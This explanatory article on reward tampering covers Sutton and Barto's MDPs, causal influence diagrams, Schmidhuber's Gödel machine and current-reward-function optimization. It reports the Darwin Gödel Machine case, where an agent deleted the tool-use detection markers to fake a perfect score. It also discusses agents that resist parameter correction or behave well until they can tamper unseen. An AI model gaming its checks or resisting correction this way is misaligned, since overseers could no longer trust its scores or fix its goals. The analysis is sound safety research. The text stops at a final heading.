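# Reward-tampering safety arguments that assume an incorruptible reward computation

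## What a reward computation is, and what it means to assume it cannot be corrupted

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high score. Researchers call the program, or the robot it steers, the agent, and they call the numerical score it receives after each action the reward. Some worry that a capable enough agent could raise the reward by interfering with whatever produces it, instead of doing the task. Several have proposed designs that would remove any reason to interfere, and have supported them with proofs.

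The proofs treat some part of the reward computation as a mathematical function, which cannot be altered. In a working system, the same computation is a physical process in a machine, and an agent, a careless person or a hardware fault can alter it. How far a proof applies to such a system therefore depends largely on which part it assumes to be incorruptible, and on whether its conclusion still holds when that part is physically implemented.

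### Where the standard model puts the reward

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), presents as a loop. At each time step the agent sees the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. A single function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ with reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property), so the state has to include every fact about the past that affects future states and rewards. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of its rewards.

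The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Suppose, for illustration, that a search finds two cans on average and waiting brings one. If a low battery lasts through nine searches in ten, searching gives an average reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 in the next step, which is better than waiting. If it lasts through only seven in ten, searching gives 0.5, so waiting is better for that step.

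A small table of states, actions, probabilities and rewards lists everything the robot can do, and no row lets it change the rewards column. Sutton and Barto leave such a row out on purpose. They count whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, and they put the reward computation there because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a rule for drawing the boundary between agent and environment, not a finding about robots. Placing the reward computation in the environment does not by itself protect it, because the agent's actions affect the environment.

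In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the secure feedback assumption as the assumption that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. They think this is unrealistic for many real applications, because the agent and the mechanism that scores it are part of the same causally connected world.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the same difficulty more generally. Their character Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he never has to think about himself as part of it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clean input and output channels, she is smaller than the world she has to model, she can reason about and modify herself, and she is made of the same sort of stuff as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call models like Alexei's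 dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. An embedded agent's score is held in some physical object in its environment. They imagine programmers who press a button whenever the agent does something they like; a clever enough reward maximizer would do better by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers like. In their view, sealing the button into a box inside the agent doesn't remove the motive, since the agent can try to take control of the box.

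An MDP can hide this problem even when its state is very large. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) suggests that, for an agent acting in the wider world, the state might be that of the entire universe. The state then includes the machine that computes the reward, but the MDP also represents that computation as a reward function, a rule outside the state that assigns a number to it. Assuming an incorruptible reward means assuming that the machine's output always matches the function's.

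### Two rewards where the model has one

Suppose a computer in the corner of the office scores the can robot. A sensor in the robot's bin sends a radio signal whenever a can drops in, a program on the computer turns the signals into a number, and the computer sends that number to the robot. The sensor, radio link, program, memory and processor, along with anyone who updates the program, make up the *reward process*. The program as it exists on that computer is the *implemented reward function*.

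Everitt and colleagues write $\Theta_*$ for the reward function the designer had in mind and $\Theta_t$ for the one installed at time $t$. The *intended reward* in state $S_t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, and the *observed reward*, the number the agent receives, is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, whereas a standard MDP uses one symbol for both.

The robot can make these two numbers differ without touching the computer. It might tip its bin onto the floor and collect the same cans again. The program counts correctly, but its rule is faulty because it rewards cans entering a bin when the designer wanted a tidy office. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming and distinguishes it from *reward tampering*, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. The robot would be tampering if it edited the program to count each can a thousand times. The designer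 needs a better reward function to prevent gaming, but that may not help against tampering, where the integrity of the software and hardware matters more. The paper lists the places where an agent might interfere: the human feedback that trains a reward function, the observations that go into it, its code, and the machine register that holds the result.

Some cases fall between tampering and gaming. If the robot waggles its gripper in front of the bin sensor, the program is intact but receives false input. This is tampering because the sensor belongs to the reward process, though Everitt and colleagues also describe it as a special variety of gaming.

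*Wireheading* is an older term for an agent seizing or stimulating its own reward mechanism. It alludes to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and forgot to eat.

This is improper only because it violates the designer's expectations. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the implemented reward function as influencing it by breaking a condition the designer takes for granted, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. They point out that nobody could therefore identify tampering from an MDP alone. If the can robot had one more action, "edit the scoring program", with a payoff of 1,000, that action would be an excellent one in the MDP, and it would be cheating only because the designer regards one particular file as "the reward function".

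### One reward as function, program and voltages

The can robot's reward has at least three descriptions.

As a *mathematical function*, it maps what happened in a time step to a number, giving one for each can and minus three for a rescue. It has no physical location or parts that can wear out.

As a *program*, it is a list of instructions for calculating that number. A program can fail to match the function, for instance if a counter overflows, but a programmer can in principle prove that it matches for every input.

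As *voltages*, the reward computation is a pattern of charge in memory and processors. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a machine that makes paperclips, in which a sensor counts the clips and sends a digital signal to the computer's input registers. The reward function uses only the contents of those registers, so any clips the sensor missed are not counted. Suppose the can robot's final reward of 1 is stored in memory as a 32-bit integer. If a fault flips the bit that stands for $2^{30}$, the robot receives 1,073,741,825, even though the function and the program have not changed.

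Computer scientists have argued for decades about the step from program to voltages. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) recounts the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 claim that program verification is impossible in principle, because a real program sits in the memory of a physical computer and no proof about the abstract program can guarantee what the computer will do. Paulson dismisses the argument. Haehnle, a computer scientist at Darmstadt, also rejects Fetzer's conclusion, distinguishing a "program", a mathematical object with an exact meaning, from "code", the executable thing that creates signals on a device. Under this distinction, a proof about the program is valid, but applying it to the code requires a further premise. Engineers usually have excellent grounds to accept that premise, but those grounds are evidence about hardware.

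That premise is *faithful execution*, meaning that the hardware computes exactly what the program specifies. *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) offers a way to state this in detail, and *Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates* (2026) restates it briefly. The account compares two ways of getting a result. In the first, the physical machine runs from an initial state to a final state, and somebody reads the final voltages as a number. In the second, somebody reads the initial voltages as numbers and applies the abstract rule to them on paper. The machine performs the computation if the two results are close enough.

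The 2013 paper requires the two routes to agree only "in the scenarios we will use it for". An ordinary computer user stays within those scenarios without trying. An agent that searches over many possible actions for a higher score may leave them, and the search favours leaving if that raises the score. From this, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) draws the strong conclusion that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because for certain sequences of actions the agent physically replaces the objective.

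### Reading a causal influence diagram

Many of the arguments about tampering use *causal influence diagrams*, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed into a general method in *Agent Incentives*. Each diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximizes, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

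The picture serves to find *instrumental goals*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause some event if it is able to cause the event and the event in turn raises what the agent optimizes. On the diagram this requires a chain of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a diamond. For the can robot, one chain is

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$$

(the robot's action changes the office, and the state of the office changes the reward), and another is

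$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The action changes the scoring program, and the program changes the reward. The designer wants the robot to earn its reward along the chain through $S_2$. Sometimes a node affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, as with a battery gauge that the robot checks before it sets off. The only possible instrumental goal for the gauge is then to make it more informative.

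The diagrams can establish that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present. If no chain passes through $\Theta_2$, no choice of probabilities can make it worthwhile for the agent to influence the program. If there is such a chain (in a suitably pruned diagram), *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) states only that *some* assignment of probabilities gives the agent a reason to intervene, and others may not. For example, if the scoring program already gave the maximum reward in every state, the robot would gain nothing by editing it, even though the arrows would all be there.

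The method's conclusions thus depend entirely on which arrows are left out, and leaving one out is an assumption about the world. There are two ways to break the chain through the scoring program. Deleting $A_1 \to \Theta_2$ assumes that nothing the robot does can reach the program, which is a claim about locks, radio protocols and software bugs. Deleting $\Theta_2 \to R_2$ assumes that the later contents of the file make no difference to what the robot maximizes. A designer might arrange that by having the robot score its plans with the reward function it holds now, a proposal known as current-reward-function optimization. The graphical test has the same result for both deletions, but an engineer would have to check different things to justify each one.

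### Motive, ability and correctness

Three statements about the can robot are easy to confuse: that it has no motive to tamper, that it cannot tamper, and that it receives the number the reward function assigns to what happened. None of them implies the others.

A robot that gains nothing from changing the scoring program has no motive to plan a change, but it can still back into the table and knock the computer running it to the floor. Unless its design also gives it a reason to protect the program, it has no more reason to avoid that accident than any other.

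A robot that cannot tamper with its reward computation may still have a strong motive to do so. Locking the computer that calculates the reward in a cupboard works only until the robot finds a way in, possibly through actions that look ordinary. Some versions of *Super Mario*, for example, contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of ordinary moves. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they try to remove the motive.

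The reward can also stay correct for a long time when a robot has both the motive and the ability to tamper with it but has not yet discovered that it can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is rational for an agent whose goal is to maximize reward, since controlling the reward mechanism gives it the maximum reward at every step, even when it cannot do what people ask. Such an agent would also foresee that its operators might notice, and might behave well until it could tamper safely. Its good behaviour and correct rewards would then be poor evidence about its motives.

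The reward can also be wrong when the robot has neither the motive nor the ability to tamper with it. For example, a loose wire could make the bin sensor register each can twice.

The proofs in this field are mostly about whether an agent has a motive to tamper with its reward. They tend to assume that the reward is computed correctly, because a robot that scores its plans with its present reward function needs a processor that evaluates the function properly. Readers of such a proof can ask what can be corrupted in its model, what is held fixed, and what follows if the fixed part is physical.

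In a plain MDP, the reward function, its inputs and the delivery of the reward value are all fixed, so none of them can be corrupted. If they are physical, however, the policy that earns the most observed reward may be one that tampers with them.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a less obvious case. It models an agent whose reward changes when somebody presses a button. The agent's reward function is part of the world state, so the agent or some other process can modify it, which is already much more than the standard model allows. The paper grants that a real sensing system may fail or be misled, but its proofs assume that the sensor functions, including the one that detects the button press, "do what they say they do". If the button's sensor is a real switch and it sticks, the agent will go on collecting reward as though nobody had pressed the button. This does not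 contradict the theorem, which applies to a model in which the switch cannot stick.

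## The Gödel machine: a self-rewriting program with axioms about its own hardware

Schmidhuber (2003) had already proposed, in *Gödel Machines*, a design in which much more can change than in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the code that approves rewrites and the function that defines its goal, if it first proves that the rewrite is worth making. To prove anything about its own future, it needs premises about the computer it runs on. Schmidhuber states these as axioms, which makes the argument's assumptions about the hardware explicit.

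### From initial program to approved rewrite

The design treats everything inside the computer at time $t$ (program, working memory, inputs, clock) as one long string of bits, $s(t)$, and everything outside as an environment, $Env(t)$. A fixed rule $F$ stands for the hardware and produces each string from the one before:

$$s(t) = F(s(t-1), Env(t-1))$$

The initial program is part of this string and has two halves that run side by side. One half acts in the environment and can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other half, a *proof searcher*, runs many small proof-writing programs, spending more time on the short ones, and looks for a proof about a candidate replacement program called *switchprog*.

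The proof has to show that the replacement raises expected utility. A typical utility function is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

This is the machine's expected total reward from now until its lifetime ends at time $T$. The reward input $r(\tau)$ reaches the machine as bits inside $s$, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the environment's possible responses.

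The searcher uses this function to compare two futures. In simplified notation, it must prove the *target theorem*

$$u(\text{run switchprog now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

When a proof ends in a line of this form, a routine called check() sets a single bit and transfers control to switchprog, which can overwrite nearly everything, including the searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality covers every rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore also proves that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile, which is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem.

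### Why a bogus goal fails the test

In a list of frequently asked questions, Schmidhuber considers whether the machine could install a "bogus" utility function that gives huge rewards for nothing. He replies that it could not, because the rewrite would first have to be useful according to the present function.

Suppose the can robot is a Gödel machine with 100 time steps left, its utility function counts cans, and it collects one can per step. A candidate rewrite would install a function that awards 1,000 points per step for standing still. After the rewrite, the robot would stand still and its new function would return 100,000. But the target theorem uses the present function to score the futures with and without the rewrite. The rewritten robot would collect no cans, so its future scores 0, compared with 100 without the rewrite, and the rewrite fails. A rewrite that multiplied every score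 by a thousand but left the robot's behaviour unchanged would also fail, because the present function would score both futures at 100. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed theorem with ≥ in place of >, under which this change could pass. Current-reward-function optimization is a later, general form of the same idea.

The rule protects the utility function but not the reward inputs. Schmidhuber's typical $u$ adds up whatever arrives as $r(\tau)$. If the robot could prove that waggling its gripper in front of the bin sensor brings in more reward signals than collecting cans, a switch to waggling would pass the test under the unaltered function. Schmidhuber more or less accepts this. He writes that in "certain uninteresting environments" the best policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, and that the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.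 A designer could avoid this by defining $u$ over cans instead of signals, but the machine would then need axioms about how signals relate to cans.

### What the hardware axioms cover

The hardware axioms specify how the parts of $s$ other than the inputs may change from one cycle to the next. For a Turing machine they restate its look-up table, and for a modern processor they describe storage, registers and instruction pointers. In Schmidhuber's example axiom, a 64-bit instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, goes up by exactly one each cycle unless it would overflow or another bit signals a jump.

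This axiom does not cover a bit that fails to flip, or writes to the register from anything other than normal operation. Schmidhuber remarks that "any abstract hardware model can be fully axiomatized in a similar way", which is true, but the axioms assume that the physical hardware behaves as the model describes.

The general rule $F$ takes the environment as an argument, so the formalism could represent an environment that overwrites any bit. In the sample axioms, however, outside influence enters through the input channel. One axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits, which Schmidhuber assumes "can be changed only through external inputs", are 11. If a stray voltage set those bits to 11, they would look exactly like a genuine reward.

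Other axioms describe the initial contents of memory, the environment, the utility function, and ordinary arithmetic and probability. An instruction called state2theorem also lets the machine turn a direct reading of its memory into a theorem. Schmidhuber justifies this on the grounds that the computation so far has already demonstrated the result. He takes precautions with bits that change while the machine reads them, such as those of the instruction pointer, but these address changes the program itself makes, not damage to a memory cell.

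The optimality theorem assumes that the utility function can be formalized and that the axioms are consistent (free of contradictions), but not that the axioms are true. Axioms that describe a computer with twice the memory of the real one could be consistent. If the hardware axioms are false, the theorem still holds for the machine they describe, but a designer can't rely on it for the real machine.

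### A valid proof from a damaged cell

Suppose the robot's utility axiom gives 1 for each can and −3 for a rescue, and one bit of memory holds the minus sign. As before, a search finds two cans on average. If a low battery lasts through only seven searches in ten, searching is worth 0.5 in the next step and waiting is worth 1. Counting only that step, a rewrite that makes the robot always search on a low battery fails the test.

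A hardware fault flips the sign bit of the rescue reward, changing it from −3 to +3. The searcher reads the corrupted utility axiom from memory and calculates the value of searching as 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. It proves that the rewrite is an improvement, the rewrite passes check(), and the robot begins to run its battery flat.

Every inference in that proof is correct. If the altered axioms are consistent, the optimality theorem also applies, and the rewrite is optimal for the altered function, which rewards rescues. Worse, the rule against bogus goals now protects this altered function from correction. A rewrite that restored the minus sign would send the robot back to waiting. The machine would reject it because the altered function values waiting at 1, compared with 2.3 without the repair.

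If the machine read the cell to check for the fault, its theorems would become inconsistent. According to the axioms about its initial memory, the bit started as a minus sign, and the hardware axioms imply that it stays that way unless an instruction overwrites it. But state2theorem would produce a theorem that the bit is a plus sign. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for any switchprog. The consistency premise, which was the only barrier to bad rewrites, would have failed. To use the discrepancy as an alarm, the designer would need a procedure outside this logic that halts the machine when a reading contradicts a prediction.

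### Who checks the checker

The proof searcher and check() run on the hardware that the axioms describe. Schmidhuber writes that there is no way to call switchprog except through check(). This is true of the instructions, but a flipped bit in the instruction pointer could send the processor straight to switchprog without a proof. The searcher also cannot establish its hardware axioms by running a test, because the processor being tested would also compute the result. A second computer could check the first, which would help a good deal if the two rarely failed together, but its result would depend on its own hardware too.

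An attempt to build a Gödel machine ran into the same boundary in software. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described Sleight, a system in which programs can inspect and modify themselves while they run. They run on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. A process "can easily cripple itself", he said, but cannot crash the virtual machine, so something underneath stays fixed. Similarly, he said that a tower of interpreters, each running the one below it, can go on forever in theory but in practice needs a top, a black box whose internal state the programs cannot inspect. He also noted that automated reasoning usually assumes that its data don't change during the reasoning, which is false when the data include the reasoner's own changing state.

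Even with perfect hardware, a difficulty would remain in the logic. Löb's theorem implies that a formal system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. A proof searcher therefore cannot approve its replacement on the general ground that whatever the replacement proves in the same system will be true. LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an entry on agents that build similar or better versions of themselves, calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle. Steunebrink mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible problem for his own implementation.

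### Could probabilistic axioms cover faults?

Schmidhuber anticipates the objection about hardware, granting that "any physical hardware is error-prone". He suggests that the most realistic Gödel machine may be one whose axioms assign probabilities to what the hardware does. Its proofs would then establish statements that hold with some probability. He points out that if an outcome is predicted with probability below one, observing a different outcome need not produce a contradiction. This would handle the case where the sign bit is plus but the axioms predicted minus.

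This is a good reply, and it changes which rewrites the machine should accept. Suppose a rewrite gains the robot 5 cans if its utility code is intact but loses it 500 if the code has been damaged. If the chance of damage is one in a thousand, the expected gain is 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 500, or about 4.5 cans, and the machine should accept. At one in fifty, it is 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 500 = −5.1, and the machine should refuse. The machine could also prove that it is worthwhile to keep three copies of its utility code and go by the majority.

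But the axioms would have to include error rates for memory, processor and sensors, as well as the chance that check() accepts a bad proof. They would have to allow for failures that happen together, since one power surge can damage all three copies. They would also have to specify how the machine's own actions affect the error rates (for example, a robot that backs into the table raises them) and how people or other programs might reach the memory. Finally, the machine would have to use the original utility function to score futures in which its utility code has changed, because otherwise it would score the results of a damaged function with that same function.

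Schmidhuber describes the probabilistic version in two short paragraphs and gives no sample hardware axioms. None of the items above looks impossible to formalize, but most are measurements that somebody has to get right. A fault that the axioms rule out has no effect on the proof, however likely it is in practice. By contrast, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the theory with the axioms and the utility function supplied as "read-only data". The restatement makes them read-only by definition, but in a computer this depends on the memory chip and whatever controls it.

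### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so they test them instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, a small Python program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new agents, and has that agent edit its own source code. The system then tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real open-source software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

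The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its language model, its tests and the rules for running its archive fixed. (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit their own modification procedure.) Schmidhuber's Gödel machine predicts the result of a rewrite and judges that prediction with its present utility function before making the change. The Darwin version makes the change first and then measures the changed agent, so a change can score well by distorting the measurement.

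This happened when Zhang and colleagues set the system a different goal, which was to evolve agents that faked tool use less often. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes did this when its input grew very long. In one example, it wrote out passing results for six software tests without having run any of them. The team had the agent's code write special markers into the log at every real tool call. A detector then searched the model's plain text for those markers, which would show that the model had imitated a call. Each agent attempted three tasks, and its score was the average of its points per task. It could earn up to 1 point on a task for avoiding detected fakes, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model.

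In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 with honest improvements, such as removing fake tool output from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector missed the fake output that continued. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, published by the company where several of the researchers work, reports the same facts and adds that the team found the trick through the system's record of every code change.

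The scoring program was intact but received misleading input, as if the can robot had disconnected the spill sensor. The logging code was part of the reward process, so changing it was tampering in effect, though it is less clear that the change was planned. The team had hidden the detector from the agent, and a comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a "structured format instead of text markers", which could look like routine tidying. Selection by score would favour such an edit whatever the reason for it. But Zhang and colleagues report that agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking functions, which suggests that some of the edits were aimed at the check.

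They suggest that a future system might contain an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, explicitly assume such a boundary. Their system accepts a change only if it passes a statistical test on fresh data, and it divides a fixed error allowance among all the tests it will ever run. With an allowance of 5%, the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%. This guarantee covers sampling error and assumes that a "protected verification layer", containing the evaluator, the test and access to the data, works correctly and that no candidate change can bypass or rewrite it. Agent 114 rewrote the code that produced its evaluator's evidence, not the evaluator itself, so the protected layer would have to include that code as well.

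## Current-reward-function optimization

A planner can apply the Gödel machine's rule about rewrites without proving any theorems. It predicts the outcome of each plan, scores the predicted outcomes with its current reward function, and carries out the highest-scoring plan. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimization*. The agent would gain nothing by installing a more generous reward function, as with the bogus utility functions that a Gödel machine rejects.

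### Which reward function scores the future

A standard reinforcement learning agent whose reward program can change maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

The function installed at step $t$ scores the state at step $t$, so an agent that installs a generous function early collects generous rewards from then on. A current-reward-function optimizer that plans at step $k$ maximizes the expected value of

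$$\sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Only the subscript on $\Theta$ has changed. The function in place at planning time now scores every future state. At the next step the agent plans again with $\Theta_{k+1}$, which will usually be the same function.

Besides Schmidhuber, Everitt and colleagues credit Dewey (2011) and Orseau and Ring (2011) with early forms of the idea. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considered an agent that rewrites its utility function only if the rewrite strictly raises expected value as its present function measures it. He proved that such an agent never chooses to rewrite the function. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the intuition with a simple formula for the value of an action:

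$$V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

Here $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to reaching state $s$ after action $a$, and $u$ is its utility function. No reward signal appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting one. A chess program of this kind would try to reach a won position on the board, while one that maximizes reward would try to make its sensors report a win.

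Another forerunner, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), splits each action into two parts. One affects the environment, and the other names the policy or utility function that the agent will use next. An agent can always keep its current policy by naming it, so the model excludes faults that change the policy against the agent's choice. The 2021 account is more realistic in this respect, because anything that happens in the environment can change $\Theta_{t+1}$, including accidents, adversaries and the designer's own corrections.

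### Rocks and diamonds

The new objective doesn't specify how the agent should predict its own later actions. If its reward function changes at step 6, the agent will pursue something else from then on and may not follow the plan it made at step 5. Everitt and colleagues call this *time inconsistency* and describe two designs. A *considering* agent predicts its later actions from the reward function it will have at that time, while an *ignoring* agent plans as though its current function would guide all its later actions.

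Their running example is a small grid, in the style of the puzzle game Sokoban, where the agent pushes one diamond and three rocks around. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ starts at 1 and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ at −1. Two tiles on the grid hold these parameters, and an agent that stands on a tile flips that tile's parameter between 1 and −1.

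In an invented example that shows how the designs differ, an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent has two routes for fetching the diamond. The short route crosses the rock tile and gets the diamond into the goal area at step 6, while the long route goes around the tile and takes until step 8. If the rock tile has flipped, an agent that plans with the new function will then push in the three rocks, which arrive at steps 10, 13 and 16.

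On the long route, the diamond earns 1 point per step from step 8 to step 20, for a total of 13. All three agents agree on this but disagree about the short route.

| Route | Standard agent's prediction | Ignoring agent's prediction | Considering agent's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over the rock tile | 39 | 15 | −9 |
| Long, around the tile | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The standard agent counts the rocks with the flipped function. It expects 1 point a step for four steps, 2 for three, 3 for three and 4 for five, for a total of 39. The ignoring agent assumes it will stop after the diamond, so it expects 1 point for each of 15 steps. The considering agent foresees the rocks and scores them with its current function. It expects a total of −9, from four steps at 1, three at 0, three at −1 and five at −2.

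Both the standard agent and the ignoring agent therefore take the short route and flip the tile, and the designer gets −9 from each, but only the standard agent has a motive to flip it. Suppose instead that the rock tile lies off the short route, so that visiting it delays everything by four steps. The standard agent still visits it, because it values the detour at 23 points and going straight at 15. The ignoring agent values the detour at 11, so it goes straight. Removing the motive to tamper here prevents deliberate tampering but not accidental tampering.

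The considering agent avoids the accident, but it would avoid a correction for the same reason. If the designer decided halfway through that rocks were valuable and went to change the parameter, the agent would expect the change to make it collect rocks, which it does not currently value, so it would have a reason to barricade the tile. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can protect itself and still accept correction only if it can recognize which changes come from its user.

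An ignoring agent doesn't resist correction, but it may make correction useless. The paper's example is an agent that can start a diamond-making process nobody can stop. Even if the agent knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change its reward function once they exist, it starts the process because its current function rewards every diamond. A designer could add penalties for such actions, or for walking on the parameter tiles, but someone would then have to write a reward function that specifies the right things to avoid. The paper leaves open whether this is feasible outside small grids.

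### The assumptions behind the claims

On the causal influence diagrams, a standard agent can have an instrumental goal to tamper because of the chain $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. For the considering agent the relevant chain is longer:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1$$

The superscript means that rewards are calculated with the function held at step 1. Changing the function now matters only because it would change what the agent does at step 2. The agent can therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its reward function, but it has no reason to replace it with one that gives higher rewards. In the ignoring agent's model, the action at step 2 optimizes $\Theta_1$ whatever $\Theta_2$ contains. This removes the causal link from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, so the agent has no instrumental goal concerning $\Theta_2$.

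The claims about these two designs depend on three assumptions.

The *privacy assumption* is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Without it, the diagram gains the chain $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1$. The 2019 version of the paper mentions an environment where the assumption fails because agents read one another's programs before making a deal. If a robot's partner will cooperate only with a machine whose reward function penalizes broken promises, installing such a function gets the robot a deal that is better even according to its old function.

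The reward function must also be *uninformative*, meaning that the agent can't learn anything useful about the world from a later version. Suppose the designer updates the program whenever a truck delivers new diamonds. The agent can then learn about deliveries from the program, so it has a reason to care what the program contains, much as the can robot has a reason to want an accurate battery gauge.

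Finally, rewards must be *state-based*, meaning that the function scores things like rocks and diamonds but never the reward parameters. A function that added a bonus whenever $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ equals 1 would give even an ignoring agent a reason to flip the tile. This requirement is harder to satisfy when the parameters are physical. For example, a function that scores a whole building's electricity use includes the electricity used by the computer that stores them.

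### A tile that alters only a stored value

These assumptions concern what the reward function interacts with, but the planner also has to do arithmetic. In the paper's pseudo-code, the ignoring agent computes a value $V^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$ and returns the first action of the policy with the highest value. A computer running this pseudo-code writes each value to a memory cell and then compares the cells' contents.

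We can add a third tile to the grid, the memory tile, which moves no object and changes neither reward parameter. An agent that stands on it flips one bit in the memory cell where the planner stores the value of the plan "push in the three rocks and leave the diamond".

A planner with a correct model of the grid gains nothing by visiting the memory tile. Suppose the direct plan for the diamond is worth 15, as before, and a detour over the tile adds two steps, which reduces the value to 13. The current reward function counts objects in the goal area, not numbers in memory cells, so the planner would reject the detour even if its model predicted the tile's effect exactly. To this extent, the argument of Everitt and colleagues covers the new tile without change.

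If the memory tile is on the direct route, the ignoring agent walks over it, since the tile carries no penalty. The considering agent, as the paper's pseudo-code defines it, does the same. It predicts its later actions by backwards induction, working from the last step to the present and assuming at each step that it will take the action with the highest correctly computed value. It therefore never predicts that its later self will misread a cell. A designer could extend the model to include faulty searches, which would give the agent a reason to go around the tile.

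The rock plan brings rocks at steps 10, 13 and 16 and no diamond, so it is worth −3 − 6 − 15 = −24. If the planner stores each value in one byte, in the usual format for signed numbers, −24 is 11101000. When the tile flips the leftmost bit, the byte becomes 01101000, which is 104. The search compares 104 with 15 and selects the rock plan.

The agent had no motive to tamper, $\Theta_k$ never changed, and the predictions were correct. The search chose this plan because it had the highest *stored* value, whereas the proofs concern the plan with the highest *correct* value. If the agent replans at every step and the next search runs without error, the damage is limited to one bad move. In Sokoban, one bad move can do permanent harm, because the player can push objects but not pull them, so a rock pushed into a corner stays there.

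No tile is needed either, since a random fault could flip the same bit. What makes random faults worth worrying about is the maximum. An average over a million values would barely register a single wrong one, but a search for the largest value picks out an overestimate wherever it occurs. If each evaluation has a one-in-a-million chance of coming out higher than the best correct value, a search over a thousand plans meets such an error about once in a thousand runs. A search over a million plans meets at least one with probability

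$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Underestimates are mostly harmless, because the search would have discarded nearly all of those plans anyway. Recalculating the top-scoring plan's value before acting would catch most random faults with little extra computation, but it would miss a tile that corrupts the cell every time.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a related problem that needs no hardware fault: a planner may find policies that score well only because its learned world model is wrong. They argue that whether this conflicts with their claims depends on what counts as the agent. The whole system, optimizer and world model together, has no incentive to deceive itself, though the optimizer alone may well have "bad incentives with respect to its world model". They expect these failures to be fairly benign, since an agent with badly wrong predictions is usually ineffective.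 That is reasonable for random errors, because a random plan usually achieves nothing. It is less reassuring for the byte that reads 104, where the agent pushes rocks competently.

### What running the reward function involves

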